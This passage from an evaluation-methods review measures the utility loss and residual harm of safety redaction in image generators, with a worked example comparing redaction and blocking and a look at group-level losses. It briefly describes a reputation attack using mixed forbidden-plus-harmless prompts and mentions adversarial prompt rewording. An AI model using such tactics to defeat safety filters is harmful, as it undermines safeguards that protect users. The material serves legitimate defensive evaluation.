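Singh and colleagues describe a less obvious attack, aimed at the service's reputation, that makes utility loss partly a security problem. An attacker asks for forbidden content alongside harmless content so that the safety step visibly damages the harmless part, then uses the picture as evidence that the system doesn't work. The prompt looks like any other mixed request.

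### The procedure

No study in the table does everything a convincing measurement would need, but together the studies cover most of it. The procedure proposed below combines their methods, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

The evaluator first writes down the policy and collects three sets of requests. *Benign* requests ask for nothing the policy forbids, and should include near misses such as a man with a lollipop. *Mixed* requests have a legitimate purpose but would produce something forbidden, such as the smoker with the red bicycle. *Harmful* requests have no purpose that the service's operator wants to support. Before generating any pictures, the evaluator writes down what the user needs from the picture for each benign or mixed request.

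1. Compare each output with the undefended output for the same prompt and seed. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues used matched prompts and seeds for all their methods. A person should check that the undefended picture really contains the harm and the thing the user needs. It also helps to draw a second undefended picture with a new seed, much as Rubbert and colleagues used repeat scans, to see how often a picture fails by chance.

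2. Report the loss among redacted outputs separately from the average over all outputs, along with the share of outputs that the system redacted. The main results for Disciplined Diffusion give only the average.

3. Score the picture inside, near and outside a mask that, unlike the box in the ReVision tests, did not come from the system itself. Two people outline the harmful content on the undefended picture without seeing the redacted one. Outside the outline, PSNR and LPIPS work well enough. A narrow band around it deserves its own score, since this is where the old man's mouth and fingers are. Inside, the content was supposed to change, so a person has to judge whether the harm has gone and whether the result fits the scene. If the people drawing the outline decide that the harm lies in the whole scene, the evaluator should skip this step and rely on the next one.

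4. Test a real task. For ADNI4, Schwarz and colleagues ran the study's routine analyses on the defaced scans, and Dinh and Jin tested classifiers on unaltered photographs. The task for a generated picture is often something simple, like illustrating a worksheet. Raters can read the written need, look at one picture and say whether it would do. Provins and colleagues shuffled their scans and didn't tell raters which ones were pairs. They also kept badly defaced scans in the analysis, because excluding them could have inflated the measured effect. Raters should record missing content and misleading content separately.

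5. Measure the remaining harm with several detectors and with people. Three other evaluators ranked the methods in the TIDIER study in nearly the same order as its main classifier did, which is reassuring about the order but not about the amount of harm. People should judge every picture that any detector flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose that two detectors flag 52 of 460 redacted pictures, and people consider 34 of those harmful. They also check 102 of the other 408, which is a quarter, and find 3 more. The estimate is 34 + 4 × 3, or 46 harmful pictures, and both detectors missed about 12 of them. Duncan and colleagues advise agencies that face several possible snoopers to protect against the worst, so somebody should also try to beat the system by rewording prompts and restoring blurred regions.

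6. Include blocking and no defence as baselines. Blocking should use the same detector as redaction, so that any difference comes from the response. A black patch over the same mask and a new picture from a cleaned-up prompt are cheap additions. *InGuard* (2026) presents a system that rejects some prompts and makes others safe. It reports 57.5–73.5% less disturbance to benign requests than a separate outer filter, with equal or better safety.

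7. Plot all the options on a risk-utility map and mark the frontier. Each method needs several strengths and several seeds, because the survey studies showed that either can change the order. Thees and colleagues also plot the unaltered data as a reference point and label each step along the frontier with the extra risk per unit of utility gained. Different kinds of harm should have separate maps, since an average of nudity and smoking would hide a failure on one of them.

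### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,500 are benign, 300 mixed and 200 harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, assume the undefended model serves every legitimate request and produces something harmful for every mixed or harmful one.

The detector flags 190 benign, 270 mixed and 190 harmful requests. The service either redacts or blocks the flagged pictures, and users get the others unchanged. Redaction ruins the task for 30% of the flagged benign requests and 20% of the flagged mixed ones. It leaves some harm in 10% of the flagged mixed and harmful outputs.

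Utility loss is the share of the 9,800 benign and mixed requests whose task the safety step ruins. For redaction, this is

$$\frac{0.3\times 190 + 0.2\times 270}{9{,}800} = \frac{57+54}{9{,}800} = 1.1\%$$

Residual harm is the share of the 500 mixed and harmful requests whose output still contains something forbidden. The detector missed 40 of them, and redaction failed on another 46:

$$\frac{30 + 10 + 0.1\times(270+190)}{500} = \frac{86}{500} = 17.2\%$$

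| | No defence | Redaction | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks lost, of 9,500 | 0 | 57 | 190 |
| Mixed tasks lost, of 300 | 0 | 54 | 270 |
| **Legitimate tasks lost** | **0%** | **1.1%** | **4.7%** |
| Mixed outputs with harm, of 300 | 300 | 57 | 30 |
| Harmful outputs with harm, of 200 | 200 | 29 | 10 |
| **Residual harm** | **100%** | **17.2%** | **8.0%** |

Neither redaction nor blocking is better at both removing harm and preserving tasks. This is almost inevitable when they share a detector, because blocking is equivalent to a redaction that ruins every flagged task and leaves no harm in any flagged picture. A real redactor will nearly always ruin fewer tasks and leave more harm. If a paper reports that redaction removed more harm than blocking with the same detector, as Zhang and colleagues do in their component test, its measurement probably needs explaining.

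The choice depends on how many legitimate tasks the service is willing to lose to prevent one harmful output. Blocking prevents 46 more harmful outputs than redaction but ruins 349 more legitimate tasks, or about 7.6 for each additional harmful output prevented. That may well be too many for pictures of smoking, but it would be clearly worthwhile for much worse content. The decision is easier for a service with a fixed limit on residual harm. Only blocking meets a limit of 10%. Both methods meet a limit of 20%, so redaction is the better choice there because it ruins fewer legitimate tasks.

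The number of extra tasks that blocking ruins for each harmful output it prevents also depends on who uses the service. With ten times as many benign requests and the same detector and redactor, blocking would ruin 1,546 more tasks than redaction to prevent the same 46 harmful outputs, or about 34 tasks per output. A result from one service therefore may not hold for another, even if the software is identical.

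A test on benign requests alone would make the difference between redaction and blocking look unimportant, because redaction loses 0.6% of those tasks and blocking loses 2.0%. Among mixed requests, redaction loses 18% of tasks and blocking loses 90%. When the system flagged a legitimate request and altered the user's picture, redaction ruined the request in 111 of 460 cases, or 24%.

Retries make the safety figures worse. A harmful request gets through redaction 14.5% of the time and through blocking 5% of the time. If attempts were independent, a user who tried five times would succeed at least once 54% of the time against redaction and 23% against blocking. The true figures are probably lower, but a test of single attempts can't show by how much.

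Residual harm also counts all 86 harmful outputs equally, although 40 reached the user unchanged and the other 46 had at least some of the harm removed. A severity rating would help and would take raters little extra work.

Adding another option can change the frontier. Suppose the service could reliably separate harmful requests from mixed ones, block the harmful ones and redact the rest. It would avoid the 19 failures among redacted harmful requests without ruining any more legitimate tasks. Residual harm would fall to 13.4% and the loss would stay at 1.1%, so this combination would dominate redacting everything. Real classifiers make mistakes, which would reduce the advantage. Still, anyone proposing a redaction system that never refuses should have to show that it does better than one that sometimes refuses.

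### Unequal loss across groups

A loss of 1.1% may be acceptable if it falls on users more or less at random, but much less so if it falls mostly on the same people. The most detailed evidence on this comes from text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested filters that developers use to remove harmful or low-quality material from the web text used to train language models. These filters delete text instead of redacting pictures, but the question of who loses is the same.

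Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used software to find the people named in the documents and match them to a database, built mostly from Wikidata, that records the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. They then ran seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group disappeared. They call one of the two origin groups "post-colonial", and it includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

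| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average mentions before filtering* | *85,276* | *15,272* | *22,185* | *5,292* |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
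| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful language, and each removed the largest share of mentions from one of the two groups of women. The difference is negligible with Perspective but large with profanity-check, even though profanity-check removed only about 0.3% of all mentions. Women account for about a fifth of the mentions in the samples and about half of those that profanity-check removed. If losses in the worked example followed the same pattern, the loss would be 2.8% for a fifth of the legitimate requests and 0.7% for the rest, but still 1.1% overall.

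Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make women more underrepresented in training data. Their counts support this, but the effect on the whole dataset is small. Women's share of mentions falls from 21.5% to about 21.2% with the Shutterstock list, and by less with profanity-check. The last two filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, removed more mentions of men, and the OpenWebText version raised women's share to nearly 25%. For redaction, the removal rates matter more than the composition of what is left, because each ruined picture is a loss to a particular user.

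A higher removal rate doesn't prove that a filter makes more mistakes about a group. Among the removed mentions of Western women, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the top five occupations for Western women before filtering. For men, the occupations in the removed mentions were much the same as before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing some of this material isn't necessarily bad, but their counts don't separate correct removals from false alarms. They also counted only people with an entry in the database, which has more men than women and more Westerners than others.

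A redaction study can avoid that ambiguity by counting losses only among legitimate requests. For group $g$,

$$\text{loss}_g = p_g \times q_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the group's legitimate requests that the system flags, and $q_g$ is the share of those that redaction ruins. A high $p_g$ points to the detector and a high $q_g$ to the editor, so the two numbers suggest different repairs.

Both can vary between groups. The choice of detector changed which group lost most. Post-colonial women lost most under HateBase, whose most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", while the Shutterstock list mostly caught sexual words. Even classifiers built for similar purposes disagreed, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. A breakdown by group therefore goes out of date when the service changes its detector.

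For the editor, the best evidence comes from brain scans. *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts* found that afni_refacer succeeded less often with the youngest participants, while pydeface had trouble with the oldest. Since the failures were specific to each program, a scan that one program fails to deface may still work with another. Testing particular groups separately, as Russell and colleagues did with adults with Down syndrome, can find such failures.

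Sometimes the difference comes from the policy itself. Following common rules, Singh and colleagues counted exposed female breasts as nudity but not bare male chests. Even a perfect detector would flag more pictures of women under that definition, and a service should know how many of those pictures had a legitimate use.

### A version for small teams

This procedure takes far more work than computing CLIP scores for a set of captions, and a small research team could reasonably object to that. Most of the work is human judgement, which a smaller version can limit to about 200 requests.

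Half of them should be harmless requests that the system flagged by mistake. Finding these takes computer time but little labour. Zhang and colleagues already ran 25,000 harmless captions through their system, so they would only have had to record which ones it flagged. At the 2% rate in the worked example, it would have flagged 500, and the team could have picked 100 of those at random.

The other 100 should be mixed requests. Singh and colleagues built their newer benchmark partly for this purpose, and it includes 200 pictures that combine something forbidden with an unrelated harmless object, such as a bicycle or a violin. Somebody would have to add a sentence about what the user needs to each picture.

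Three people then judge each undefended picture, and another three judge its redacted version. Each person decides whether the picture would serve the stated need and whether it contains anything the policy forbids. That makes 1,200 judgements, or under seven hours at 20 seconds each. Singh and colleagues spent slightly longer on 36 pictures. Blocking needs no extra pictures, because it fails every flagged task and leaves no harm in the flagged outputs. For purely harmful requests, the team can report the usual detector scores and the share the system missed.

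A sample of this size gives rough estimates. If redaction ruins 20 of the 100 mixed tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. That is easily precise enough to tell redaction from blocking, which would ruin all 100, but not to rank two redactors that ruin 20% and 25%. The sample can also reveal only very large differences between groups. The team can still publish the result for each picture, along with who appears in it, so that others can pool the data.

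The smaller version leaves out hand-drawn masks, multiple strengths and attackers who adapt. A team could postpone these until it has a system it wants to deploy. ADNI worked in a similar order, choosing its defacing program first and testing it again before adopting it.
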